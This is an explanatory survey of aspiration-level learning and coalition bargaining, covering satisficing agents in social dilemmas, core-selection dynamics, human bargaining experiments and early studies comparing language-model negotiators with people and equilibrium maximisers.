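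Two agents choosing at random both contribute fully only once in 121 rounds on average, so their aspiration levels have to fall slowly for them to find full contribution in time. When they miss it, they tend to settle on slightly smaller contributions, which is why average payoffs for two agents stayed fairly high in Stimpson and Goodrich's simulations even when each agent had 20 units.

Larger groups did worse, and with around ten agents and several units each, the average payoff fell towards 0.5, which is what agents would get by choosing at random. Stimpson and Goodrich also state that a group will probably reach full cooperation if all agents start with high, similar aspiration levels and adjust them slowly enough. The simulations suggest that larger groups have to adjust much more slowly.

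Other simple learners cooperate less. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, report that when agents could only give everything or nothing, Q-learners cooperated about 40 percent of the time in pairs and 20 percent in groups of ten. Q-learning is a common method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. A Q-learner drifts towards the best reply to what the others are currently doing, which in this game is to give nothing. A satisficer with a high enough aspiration level leaves mutual defection because the payoff is below that level, even though no other action would give a higher payoff against a defector.

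Crandall and Goodrich also studied games other than social dilemmas. They call an outcome efficient if no other outcome would make every agent better off by more than a small amount. In every two-agent game with a fixed list of actions, some range of aspiration levels will probably lead slow learners to settle on an efficient outcome. A few games with more agents have no such range. Among randomly generated games with three agents and two actions each, 2.6 percent lacked one when there were two possible payoff values, and 0.4 percent when there were ten. Even when the range exists, an agent that doesn't know the game can't tell where it lies, so the agent's starting level may fall outside it.

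### What a hostile partner can do

A learner with many actions could settle on giving something to partners that never give back. Suppose it has 10 units. Against permanent defectors, giving nothing yields a payoff of 0 and every contribution yields less, so the learner's aspiration level falls below 0 unless it settles on giving nothing. For a while, giving nothing is still the only action that meets this level. If the learner doesn't pick that action before the level falls to the payoff from giving one unit, it may settle on giving one unit forever.

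Stimpson and Goodrich calculate how likely the learner is to avoid this. Let λ be the share of the old level that it keeps each round. If its level starts at 0 or above, the window lasts at least

T = log_λ((M − 1)/M) − 1

rounds, and the learner finds the right action with a probability of at least 1 − (M/(M + 1))^T. With 10 units and a λ of 0.99, this guarantees a probability of only about 60 percent. With a λ of 0.999, it guarantees more than 99.99 percent. Narrowly missing the right action isn't very costly either, since giving one unit loses only a tenth as much as giving all ten.

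A partner that knows the learner's rule is more dangerous than one that always defects, but in the prisoner's dilemma above it gains nothing in the long run by exploiting the learner. After a payoff of 0, the learner defects in the next round, so a partner that gets 5 in one round gets at most 1 in the next. Its long-run average therefore can't exceed the 3 it would get by cooperating.

That protection depends on the payoffs. Suppose defecting against a cooperator yields 6 instead of 5, and the learner starts out cooperating with an aspiration level of 3, which moves halfway toward its latest payoff each round. A partner that repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates once gets 6, 1 and 3, an average of 3.33. The learner gets 0, 1 and 3, an average of 1.33. The occasional 3 keeps the learner's level above the payoff of 1 from mutual defection, so it goes back to cooperating.

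Crandall and Goodrich call this method pumping and give an example in which it does more damage. Action A pays the learner 4 or −9, and action B pays 2 or 3, so the learner can guarantee itself 2 by playing B. An opponent that can see the learner's aspiration level and next action lets it earn 3 until it is no longer satisfied with 2. When the learner then tries A, the opponent makes sure it gets −9. The loss shrinks if the learner adjusts its level more slowly, because the level then stays closer to its true long-run average payoff. But if there is also an action that never pays more than 1.8, repeated pumping can eventually leave the learner stuck playing it.

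An opponent can do this without seeing inside the learner. In that second game, a learning algorithm called WoLF-PHC held the satisficer below its guaranteed payoff when the satisficer's aspiration level moved 1 percent per round, but not when it moved 0.1 percent. Crandall and Goodrich propose a modified rule called SALT, which occasionally resets its aspiration level and learns which levels lead to high payoffs. They prove that, whatever the others do, SALT's long-run average payoff is almost as high as the most it could guarantee by always playing the same action.

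This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 6, the learner can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so an average of 1.33 already exceeds the guarantee. SALT rules out the worst losses, but an owner who wants a fair share of the gains needs further protection.

### When payoffs are noisy

Under the simple rule, any shortfall is a reason to switch actions. If two cooperators have aspiration levels of 3 and their payoffs vary randomly by up to 0.2 in either direction, each will fall short about half the time and may defect because of the noise alone. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) addresses this by having each agent adjust its behavior gradually. The agent keeps a probability for each action and raises the probability of the action it has just taken. The increase is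 proportional to the payoff, and it is smaller if the payoff is below the aspiration level.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, has an aspiration level of 2 and uses a step size of 0.1. If an action pays 3, its probability rises from 50 to 65 percent. If it pays 1, its probability would rise to 55 percent without the aspiration level, but rises only to 52.5 percent if the agent subtracts half of the payoff's shortfall below 2. The smaller increase leaves more time to explore the alternative. One bad payoff therefore can't overturn an established habit. The agent also occasionally picks an action at random, so it never stops exploring.

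Chasparis requires the aspiration level to change more slowly than the action probabilities, for example with a step of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The level then reflects many past payoffs, so much of the noise averages out. Chasparis proves that, for any number of agents and actions, a much simpler finite process is enough to work out which outcomes the agents favour in the long run, as long as payoffs are positive and the noise is bounded.

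The second part of the work applies this result to weakly acyclic games, in which agents can always reach an equilibrium through a series of moves that each benefit the agent making them. The results are useful for coordinating agents whose measurements are unreliable. But the only equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so the results are not evidence that noisy learners will cooperate in a social dilemma.

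### Trial and error in coalition games

In a coalition game, a disappointed agent can look for new partners as well as lower its demand. *Uncoupled Aspiration Adaptation Dynamics Into the Core* (Nax, 2019) studies agents that know their own past payoffs and the others' past actions, but not the others' payoffs. The agents reach the core in finite time with probability one if it is not empty, and otherwise cycle through all the coalitions forever.

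The idea behind this goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. When an outcome is outside the core, some coalition could make all its members better off, and agents that keep experimenting will eventually try it. In the unequal game, the agents can therefore settle if the whole group earns 130 but not if it earns 100. The greedy demand process settles in both cases.

When the core contains many divisions, the way agents adjust their demands can determine which one they reach. *Equity and Power in a Cooperative Trial-and-Error Game* (Issleib, 2015) modifies an earlier model by Nax. When the demands add up to exactly what the whole group earns, a randomly chosen agent raises its demand by a small step. The group can no longer meet every demand, so the coalition with the largest total demand that can still be met receives what it demands. An agent outside that coalition then lowers its demand,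 and agents with larger demands are more likely to do so.

This biases the process towards equality. Suppose two agents share 100 and demand 60 and 40. Each is equally likely to ask for 1 more, which makes a deal impossible. The agent with the larger demand backs down about 60 percent of the time, so on average its demand falls. In a larger game, smaller coalitions can limit this movement towards equality. If the whole group in the unequal game earns 130 and the demands are (30, 50, 50), agent 1 can't raise its demand for long, because agents 2 and 3 can earn their combined 100 without it.

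Issleib proves that with three agents and a non-empty core, demands are near the core division closest to an equal split most of the time. In this version of the unequal game, that division is (30, 50, 50). Sawa (2018), in *Stochastic stability under logit choice in coalitional bargaining problems*, reaches nearly the same division with agents who vote on proposals and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. As mistakes become rare, these agents favour the core division whose largest payoff is smallest, which here is very close to (30, 50, 50) if they bargain in small steps. In a 2010 model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, which Sawa discusses, patient and fully rational agents choose the core division with the largest product of payoffs, which is also (30, 50, 50).

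Three accounts of how agents choose therefore lead to the same prediction in this game. This agreement is encouraging for an observer who doesn't know which account is right, but it may not carry over to larger groups. Issleib finds that, with four agents, one that belongs to two important pairs can sometimes shift the outcome from equality in its own favour.

### Markets with two sides

The theory is more detailed for markets in which each deal pairs one agent from each side, such as a firm and a worker. The core of such a market is never empty. Nax and Pradelski (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games*, study agents that don't know anyone else's payoffs, past actions or aspiration levels. Two agents from opposite sides meet at random and make bids. An agent that already has a partner sometimes asks for more than it now earns. If both agents stand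 to gain, they leave any current partners, form a pair and take their new payoffs as their aspiration levels. If an agent without a partner fails to make a deal, it sometimes lowers its aspiration level.

In Nax and Pradelski's example, firm 1 can earn 20 with worker 1, and firm 2 can earn 20 with worker 3. Either firm can earn 11 with worker 2, and the other pairs earn nothing. At first firm 2 is matched with the wrong worker.

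| Step | Firm 1 and worker 1 | Firm 2 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 and 7 | 10, with worker 2 | 1 | Single, wants 10 | 31 |
| Worker 3 lowers its level | 13 and 7 | 10, with worker 2 | 1 | Single, wants 9 | 31 |
| Firm 2 changes partner | 13 and 7 | 11, with worker 3 | Single, wants 1 | 9 | 40 |
| Worker 2 lowers its level | 13 and 7 | 11, with worker 3 | Single, wants 0 | 9 | 40 |

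No agent can now do better. Worker 2 would work for its minimum, but a firm that hired it would get at most 11, and both firms already have that much. Nax and Pradelski prove that agents reach the core in finite time with probability one from any starting point. The earlier glove market is a game of this kind, and the owner without a partner keeps lowering its demand, as in Hamed and Shamma's process.

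Random shocks to payoffs then make some core divisions last longer than others. Firm 1 would leave for worker 2 if it got less than 11, and it can get at most the full 20. At 13, a loss of 3 is enough to make it leave. At 15 or 16, near the middle of the range, neither side leaves unless it loses at least 5. If each additional dollar makes a shock ten times rarer, the pair is a hundred times less likely to break up in a given round at 15 or 16 than at 13. Nax and Pradelski prove that, as shocks become rare, the agents spend almost all their time in the least core, the set of core divisions that can withstand the largest shocks.

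These divisions, which Nax and Pradelski call equitable, can be very unequal. An even split of 10 and 10 between firm 1 and worker 1 isn't in the core. In a housing market taken from earlier work, one seller keeps about $5,667 of a $6,000 gain and the buyer gets $333. The divisions are fair only in that they take account of what each agent could get elsewhere. They arise even if no agent cares about fairness, because the more balanced divisions last longer.

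### How long the learning takes

Agents that reach a good outcome "in finite time" may still take longer than their owners can wait. Nax's theorem, like Nax and Pradelski's, guarantees that agents reach the core but doesn't give a useful limit on the number of rounds. Nax and Pradelski's proof shows that from any starting point, some sequence of bids leads to the core, but in a large market that sequence may be very unlikely to occur soon.

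Some simpler cases have better guarantees. *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange* (Nax, 2015) studies agents that divide a sum while seeing only their own payoffs. They split it almost equally most of the time, and the expected wait for an almost equal split grows quadratically, not exponentially. Issleib proves that the modified process settles into its long-run pattern fairly quickly from any starting point, both in this kind of bargaining and in three-agent coalition games.

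In social dilemmas, a designer has to choose between fast and reliable learning. Stimpson and Goodrich estimate that learning time is proportional to 1/|log λ|, so moving from 1 percent adjustments to 0.1 percent increases the typical time from around 100 rounds to around 1,000. The same change raised the guaranteed chance of resisting permanent defectors from about 60 percent to almost 100 percent. Stimpson and Goodrich accept the delay because they assume that the agents play many rounds and value the future.

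The assumption is reasonable for software that makes thousands of small trades a day with the same partners. For two firms that renegotiate a contract once a year, even 100 rounds would take a century. Two-sided markets may take longer still to settle on balanced divisions. They do so most reliably when shocks are very rare, but a market that has settled on an unbalanced division then also stays there longest before a shock dislodges it. If partners, costs or customers change in the meantime, the agents have to start learning again from aspiration levels that suited the old conditions.

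## Which theories predict what people do in coalition experiments

Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that a proposer in the majority game will keep 70 of the 100, while the separating aspiration vector gives each partner 50. Experiments in which volunteers bargain for real money can show which figure is closer to what people do. Comparing the theories fairly takes some care because some predict a single division and others allow many.

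### Scoring a prediction

A theory that allows almost every outcome is almost always right. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal therefore recommend judging a prediction by its precision as well as its error rate. Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, analysed a measure that combines the two:

predictive success = hit rate − area.

The hit rate is the share of observed outcomes that the theory allows, and the area is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory scores zero if it allows every outcome or if it is right only as often as a random guess.

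Suppose only pairs can form in the unequal game and payoffs are whole numbers. Agents 2 and 3 can divide their 100 in 101 ways, agents 1 and 3 their 80 in 81 ways, and agents 1 and 2 their 60 in 61 ways, which makes 243 possible deals. The hit rates in the table are invented.

| Theory | Deals allowed | Area | Hit rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner gets at least 5 | 213 | 88% | 98% | 10 |
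| Each partner gets within 5 of its demand in (20, 40, 60) | 33 | 14% | 60% | 46 |
| Each partner gets exactly its demand in (20, 40, 60) | 3 | 1% | 25% | 24 |

The vague theory is rarely wrong but does only slightly better than chance, while the exact theory is impressive when it is right but misses every deal that differs from its prediction by even 1.

The score also depends on how the experimenter counts the possible outcomes. The measure treats 37 and 40 as equally likely, although people prefer round numbers. A theory that predicted only multiples of 10 might score well without explaining anything about bargaining.

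### Minimum demands from equal shares

Selten (1982), in *Equal division payoff bounds for 3-person characteristic function experiments*, proposed that players base their aspiration levels for entering a coalition on equal shares of what coalitions earn, equal shares of what a player adds by joining, and which players are stronger. The theory predicts that everyone in the coalition that forms will get at least their aspiration level.

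In the unequal game, agent 3 is the strongest and can ask for at least 50, half of the 100 it could earn with agent 2. Agent 1, the weakest, would get 40 from an equal split of the 80 it could earn with agent 3, but agent 3 has no reason to accept 40 when it could get 50 with agent 2. Agent 1 can't ask for much in the whole group either, because agents 2 and 3 can earn just as much without it.

Selten had earlier turned a similar idea into an exact rule called the equal division core. It excludes a deal if some coalition could make all its members better off by splitting its value equally. *The Core and the Equal Division Core* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) gives a formula for three-player games. In the unequal game, the formula allows the following deals.

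| Coalition | Deals allowed |
|---|---|
| Agents 2 and 3 | Agent 3 gets between 40 and 70, agent 2 gets the rest |
| Agents 1 and 3 | Only 30 for agent 1 and 50 for agent 3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | None |
| All three | Many, including (20, 30, 50) |

If agent 3 got less than 40 from agent 2, it could do better by splitting 80 equally with agent 1. If agent 2 got less than 30, it could do better by splitting 60 equally with agent 1. This rule strongly favours the pair that earns the most, whereas under the separating vector any of the three pairs could form.

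Selten tested the payoff bounds on other researchers' published three-player experiments. The main rival theory was the bargaining set, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in 1964. A deal belongs to the bargaining set if, whenever one partner threatens to leave for an outsider, the other can offer the outsider at least as much without losing anything itself. When a pair forms in the unequal game, the bargaining set gives the partners exactly their demands in (20, 40, 60). Selten's bounds had higher predictive success than the bargaining set, even though they allow more outcomes.

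Uhlich, in *Descriptive Theories of Bargaining*, modified and extended the bounds so that players' aspiration levels reflect both power and norms of justice, and the negotiation ends in a proportional division. This version predicted significantly better than the other theories on 3,088 plays of various games. Uhlich derived the bounds from general principles instead of estimating parameters from the data, so the theory's success does not come from tuning it to these results. But a theorist who already knows how people tend to bargain still has an advantage over one who worked from axioms.

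Shinoda and Funaki's more recent data provide a new test of the equal division core. In one of their games, the two strongest players could earn 120 together, the strongest and weakest could earn 100, and the remaining pair could earn 90. The equal division core predicts that when the two strongest players make a deal, the strongest gets between 50 and 75, a range that covers 21 percent of the whole-number divisions. Of 62 such deals, 57 fell in this range, for a score of about 70. In another game, the weakest pair could earn only 30, which widened the range to between 50 and 105. All 75 deals fell in the range, but the score was only 54 because the range covered many more of the possible divisions.

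The rule did worse on deals between the strongest and weakest players, only about half of which fell within what it allowed. The weakest player often gave away so much to avoid exclusion that it could have earned more from an equal split with the middle player. Shinoda and Funaki conclude that people ignored this option because that pair earned the least and hardly ever formed.

### Proposers who ask for less

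Experiments on maximising models usually reproduce the rules of Baron and Ferejohn's model exactly. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled data from all such majority-rule experiments through 2018. As the model predicts, the most common coalition was just large enough to win, proposers demanded more than they offered their partners, and most groups agreed without delay. Outcomes moved closer to the equilibrium when players had more experience or could communicate.

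Players violated the assumption of stationarity. After a proposal failed, they retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported it. A proposer who expects retaliation has a reason to ask for less. This is one possible explanation for the gap between predicted and actual shares, and it does not require the proposer to care about fairness.

People also reject small offers. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, had groups of three divide $30 by majority vote. When delay does not reduce the money, the model predicts that the proposer will keep $20 and a partner will accept $10. Partners refused such small shares, so proposers had much less power than predicted. In another version, the money shrank by half after each failed proposal, and the model predicts that the proposer's share will rise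 to $25. Proposers' shares did rise, but by much less than predicted.

The experiment also tested Gamson's Law, which predicts that parties in a coalition share its gains in proportion to the votes they bring. In some groups, two players had 45 votes each and the third had 9. Any two players still formed a majority, so Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts the same shares as with equal votes. Under Gamson's Law, the small player gets only 17 percent when it joins a large one, so both large players should prefer it as a partner. The changes in behaviour across versions of the experiment were closer to the predictions of Baron and Ferejohn's model than to those of Gamson's Law.

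However, when Fréchette and colleagues analysed their data with the statistical methods researchers use on real governments, they found some support for Gamson's Law. They attribute most of this support to the rule for choosing proposers. If large parties propose more often, they earn more on average, even though their votes give them no extra power once bargaining starts.

*Demand bargaining* gives a sharper test of how much the rules matter. Players take turns stating what they want, and a majority forms a coalition as soon as its members' demands are compatible. *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) compared this procedure with Baron and Ferejohn's in groups of five. In some groups everyone had one vote, and in others one player had three. The table gives the share that fully rational players would get when they move first.

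| First mover | If players make offers | If players state demands |
|---|---|---|
| Any player, when all have one vote | 60% | 33% |
| The player with three votes | 86% | 75% |
| A player with one vote, when another has three | 57% | 25% |

Players with one vote gained somewhat from moving first under both procedures, while the player with three votes gained hardly anything. This advantage differed far less between procedures than the theory predicts. Statistical tests could identify the procedure from the deals of simulated rational players but not from people's deals. An observer who sees only the final agreements may therefore be unable to tell which rules produced them.

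### Harder games and more equal splits

In all these games a proposer has to judge how little a partner will accept. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) made this judgement harder by adding rounds. Three players divided a prize by majority vote and received fixed fallback payoffs if every proposal failed. The game lasted at most one, two or three rounds, and waiting cost nothing.

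To see why extra rounds cause trouble, suppose the prize is 100, players 1, 2 and 3 propose in that order, and their fallbacks are 20, 30 and 40. In the last round, player 3 would offer player 1 its fallback of 20 and keep 80. In the second round, player 2 would offer player 1 the same 20 and leave player 3 with nothing. Player 3 therefore gains nothing by refusing in the first round, so player 1 can get player 3's vote and keep the entire 100, even though player 3 has the highest fallback and would seem to need the largest offer.

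The table shows what students at the California Institute of Technology offered when they chose one partner who was weak in this sense.

| Maximum rounds | Proposer's average share | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 9% |
| 2 | 69% | 7% |
| 3 | just over 50% | 62% |

Students at the University of California, Irvine, where mathematics scores are lower, already had difficulty in two-round games. Nearly two thirds of their offers to a single partner in those games went to the stronger one, who looked weaker because of a smaller fallback. Across both universities, first proposers in three-round games received less than half the prize on average, although the theory predicts that they always get at least half.

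A stable preference for fairness does not explain this pattern, because the same kinds of people took advantage of weak partners when the game was simple. Voters' behaviour also changed between games. At both universities, inequality had a detectable effect on votes in three-round games but not in one-round games. Given how people voted, proposers who offered a weak partner nearly half were close to maximising their own payoffs.

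Agranov and colleagues also show that a selfish maximiser can have good reason to offer half when it knows very little about the others. Suppose the proposer thinks that a partner's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. It expects r if the partner refuses. An offer of x then succeeds with probability x/100, so the proposer expects

(x/100)(100 − x) + (1 − x/100)r.

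The proposer's expected payoff is highest at x = (100 − r)/2, where x is the offer and r is what the proposer expects to get after a refusal. If it expects nothing, it should offer 50. If it expects 20, it should offer 40. A proposer can therefore offer an equal split out of caution, without any aspiration level or taste for fairness.

Complexity doesn't always have this effect. Results are mixed in two-person experiments, where nobody has to choose a partner. Agranov and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton in which outcomes were less equal in a two-round game than in a one-round game.

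### Bargaining without turns

Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, let three players propose and accept divisions at any moment by clicking on a screen, which is closer to real negotiation than having a computer choose the next proposer. The group received 12 points for every second in which at least two players agreed on a division. Players could abandon a deal whenever they liked, so the experiment was close to the majority game with endless counter-offers. The table covers the last 10 of 20 games.

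| Division of 12 points | Share of agreement time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Other splits between two players | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Other splits among three players | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

The most common type of deal, an equal split between two players, lasted only about 2 seconds on average. Most switches followed short-sighted self-interest. For instance, when two players shared 6 and 6, the third could offer one of them 7 and take 5. An equal three-way split lasted three times as long, even though any two players could raise their payoffs from 4 to 6 by leaving the third out. A player who expects to be left out a third of the time would also average 4 from two-player deals, so leaving the three-way split adds risk without a lasting gain. Tremewan and Vanberg find evidence that risk aversion and concern for fairness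 may both explain why the three-way split was popular, and that loyalty can also hold coalitions together.

Deals between two players took up 46 percent of the time in the first ten games and 66 percent in the last ten, so people did not become more inclusive with experience.

In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) gave groups of three players five minutes to negotiate by written chat. All three together could earn 100. One player was indispensable and could also earn a smaller amount with just one of the others. Raising this smaller amount gives the indispensable player more power, because they can more credibly threaten to leave someone out. The table compares the indispensable player's average payoff with the payoffs predicted by the Shapley value and the nucleolus, a rule that makes the least satisfied coalition as satisfied as possible.

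| Value of a pair | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 33 | 34 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | 35 |
| 90 | 63 | 90 | 41 |

Power had almost no effect until excluding a player became a serious threat. The nucleolus predicts this pattern, but it greatly overestimates the payoff when the pair can earn 90. Equal splits were the most common outcome in every version, and the indispensable player got more than 50 only in deals that left someone out. In a separate game, both rules gave zero to a player who added nothing to any coalition, but that player received about 20 out of 100 on average.

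Chat may have made exclusion more uncomfortable, since players spent much of their time on small talk. They often made fairness arguments, but most bargaining messages used other arguments.

Shinoda and Funaki used the same kind of free timing to test whether three-way deals are more likely when the core is non-empty. Their groups played ten games in which all three players could earn 120 together. All three joined the deal in 285 of 600 negotiations when the core was non-empty, compared with 82 of 600 when it was empty. A public chat window also made three-way deals more likely.

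However, the empty core may not have caused the difference. In four of the five games with an empty core, the weakest player added nothing to what the two strongest could earn together. The table groups the games by how much the weakest player added.

| Weakest player adds | Core | Games | Groups in which everyone joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty | 4 | 12% |
| 20 | Empty | 1 | 22% |
| 20 | Not empty | 2 | 26% |
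| 30 | Not empty | 2 | 48% |
| 50 | Not empty | 1 | 91% |

When the weakest player added 20, it mattered little whether the core was empty. The amount that player added had a much larger effect. In the last game, an equal three-way split also pays everyone 40, while the best pair could pay its members only 35 each, so players need only compare equal shares to see that including everyone is better.

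In Okada's model, patient maximisers almost always form the whole group when the core is not empty, but in the four games with smaller non-empty cores people did so only 37 percent of the time. The experiment did not follow Okada's rules for making proposals, so this is not a strict test, but it suggests that a stable division does little to bring the whole group together if people can't easily find it. In one game the core contained just one division, (70, 30, 20), and only one of the 31 groups that included everyone chose it.

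### Simple learners with human payoffs

Researchers can also test aspiration-based agents by having them play the same games as people. In *A Model of Human Behavior in Coalition Formation Games*, Chavez and Kimbrough simulated five games from an experiment that James Kahan and Amnon Rapoport published in 1974. Only pairs of players could earn anything in these games. Each simulated agent kept a separate aspiration level for each possible partner. After a deal with a partner, the agent moved its level for that partner a fifth of the way towards the payoff it received.

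A greedy agent approached the partner from whom it expected the most, demanded that amount and offered the partner the rest. The partner accepted if the offer met its own aspiration level and otherwise made the next offer. A second type of agent chose its partner at random but was more likely to pick one from whom it expected more. Across the five games, the agents' average payoffs when included in a deal correlated with those of the human players at 0.98 for greedy agents and 0.96 for the second type.

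A simple formula, the separating aspiration vector, predicts the human payoffs as well as aspiration learning does, also with a correlation of about 0.98. The correlations above are therefore weaker support for aspiration learning than they seem. In the game with pair values of 118, 84 and 50, for example, the separating demands are 76, 42 and 8, and people averaged about 72, 46 and 18. The weakest player did better than the formula predicts and the strongest did worse, but the two strongest players were far from splitting their 118 equally.

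The agents could also take hundreds of rounds to settle, whereas people played each game four times and started with offers already close to the separating demands. People may have learned these demands beforehand, since they had practised at length and sometimes watched others play, or they may have worked them out by reasoning. The agents' winning coalitions included the strongest player less often than people's did, and the weakest player more often.

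### Limited reasoning and the taste for fairness

The success of Selten's and Uhlich's theories does not prove that people satisfice, because a maximiser that cares about fairness can behave the same way. Suppose a player in the majority game values a deal at its own payoff minus half of any amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. An offer of 40 leaves the partner with 60, so the player values it at 40 − 10 = 30. If refusing is also worth 30 to this player, it accepts any offer of 40 or more, as would a satisficer with an aspiration level of 40.

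The fairness-minded maximiser and the satisficer would respond differently to a change in the rules. If the value of refusing falls to 20, the fairness-minded maximiser will accept 35, while the satisficer will hold out for 40 until experience lowers its aspiration level. A purely selfish maximiser would lower its limit by 10, the full drop in the value of refusing. The experiment with shrinking prizes found a real effect, but a much smaller one than selfish maximising predicts, which fits either a taste for fairness or a slowly falling aspiration level. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track what the same people accept as conditions change.

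There is good evidence that some people care about others' payoffs. Players gave a fifth of the money to someone who added nothing and could not threaten them, which is hard to explain otherwise. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, also treats concern for others as a reason to share with a player outside the majority. But this concern can't be the whole explanation, because players in Tremewan and Vanberg's later games spent two thirds of agreement time in deals that gave the third player nothing.

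Selten thought that norms explain only part of the pattern. His chapter *Equity and coalition bargaining in experimental three-person games* (1987) accepts that equity strongly influences how people divide money, but argues that people's judgments of what they can reasonably demand explain most of the results better than a wish to conform. When several players must all agree or get nothing, their positions are the same, which already suggests equal shares. On this account, people base their demands on equal shares whether or not they think equality is morally right.

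Agranov and colleagues' results fit this account well. People abandoned equal splits when they could see who was weak and returned to them when they couldn't. This is evidence for limited reasoning, but a cautious maximiser who is unsure what others will accept would also offer half. Equal shares and outside opportunities predict people's deals better than the equilibrium for selfish maximisers does. The experimental evidence that people satisfice is much weaker.

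### From people to software agents

An agent that negotiates with people may solve a three-round game perfectly and still have its offer refused, because its human partners may not realise that they are in a weak position. The most profitable offer can then be a nearly equal split with one partner. The agent might do better with an unequal offer in a one-round game, where people can more easily see what they would get by refusing.

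The results are much weaker evidence of how software agents will bargain with one another. People converge on equal shares because they have common norms, find some calculations difficult and can't be sure what others will accept. A programmed negotiator has these traits only if its designer includes them. Two agents that calculate well, and correctly treat each other as doing so, could settle on very unequal shares. A language model may have learned a tendency toward equal splits from human writing, but only observation can establish whether that tendency persists when the stakes, the instructions or the partners change.

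Selten's measure doesn't depend on whether the bargainers are people, so a firm could record its agents' deals and use the measure to compare how well the equal division core, the separating vector and an equilibrium model predict them. The firm should also record rejected offers, because the final agreements alone may not be enough to predict how an agent will respond to a new proposal.

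## How language-model agents bargain compared with maximisers and people

In experiments so far, newer language-model agents close nearly every deal worth making, but they miss gains that a maximiser would take and respond too weakly to factors that would matter to a maximiser. Some of this behaviour looks like satisficing, though there is little evidence that the agents set and adjust aspiration levels.

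Models also change faster than researchers can test them. As of December 2026, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in these experiments are all at least one major version behind the companies' current ones.

### Similar totals from different trades

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and maximisers in the same trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, and each player privately values every other colour at a random amount between $0.10 and $1.00. On its turn, a player offers chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two reply at the same time, and if both accept, a random draw decides which of them trades. After three turns each, the players earn the increase in the value of their chips.

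Suppose player 1 values a blue chip at $0.20, player 2 values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If player 1 gives five blue chips for three green ones, it gains $0.50 and player 2 gains $3.00. If it gets eight green chips for the same five blue ones, it gains $3.00 and player 2 gains $0.50. The total gain is $3.50 either way.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games with chips of two, three or four colours. They then repeated the games using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same chips and valuations. Both models date from May 2024 and are now at least two major versions behind.

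They also programmed Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each set of valuations the others might have. The agents propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves, accept any trade that benefits them, and use each reply to rule out valuations. They maximise their gain from each trade without planning for later ones. The table gives each type's total gain as a percentage of the most a planner could achieve by knowing all the valuations and making no one worse off.

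| Players | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |

The Bayesian agents' lead over people was statistically significant with three and four colours but not with two. Prompting the language models to think of three trades and pick the best made little difference.

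GPT-4o earned about as much as people did overall, but made different trades. In the three-colour game, people's successful proposals exchanged about one chip for one chip and earned the proposer $1.21 on average. GPT-4o's successful proposals offered about 1.8 chips for each chip requested and earned it $0.44. The Bayesian agents asked for slightly more chips than they gave and earned $3.17.

GPT-4o agents accepted most of one another's generous offers, whereas people rejected more of the offers they received. The Bayesian agents' proposals often failed. A Bayesian responder accepts any gain, so a proposal fails only when it would benefit neither responder or the responders lack the chips.

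When players pay in green chips, a generous price doesn't reduce the group's total earnings, because it only moves money from one trader to the other. An agent that concedes on its own turn also benefits when the others concede on theirs. The same habit would lose an agent a lot of money against Bayesian agents, but every group consisted entirely of people, of one language model or of Bayesian agents, so the results don't show who would gain in a mixed group.

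Some of the generosity was unintentional and hurt the models' own results. GPT-4o often traded away chips that it needed for a better deal later. The models were instructed to propose only profitable trades, yet Gemini's successful proposals in the two-colour game lost it $0.31 on average. Neither a maximiser nor a satisficer with a sensible aspiration level would propose such trades.

### Slower than equilibrium and less extreme

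*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models with a computed equilibrium across 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. They negotiate the order size and the total payment. Demand averages 80 units for one type of buyer and 40 for the other, and only the buyer knows its type. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and can send messages. The prompts give the payoff formulas and both sides' discount factors, but not the equilibrium strategy.

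The most profitable order equals average demand, so it is 80 or 40 units. In equilibrium, a buyer that moves first makes an offer that reveals its type, and the seller accepts. A seller that moves first makes an offer that only the high-demand buyer accepts, and the low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round 2. Maximisers would therefore take 1.25 rounds on average.

The table covers the 2,160 main negotiations, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, which are now one major version behind. The mid-tier models were smaller models from the same generation, and the baseline models, including GPT-4o-mini, were from the previous generation.

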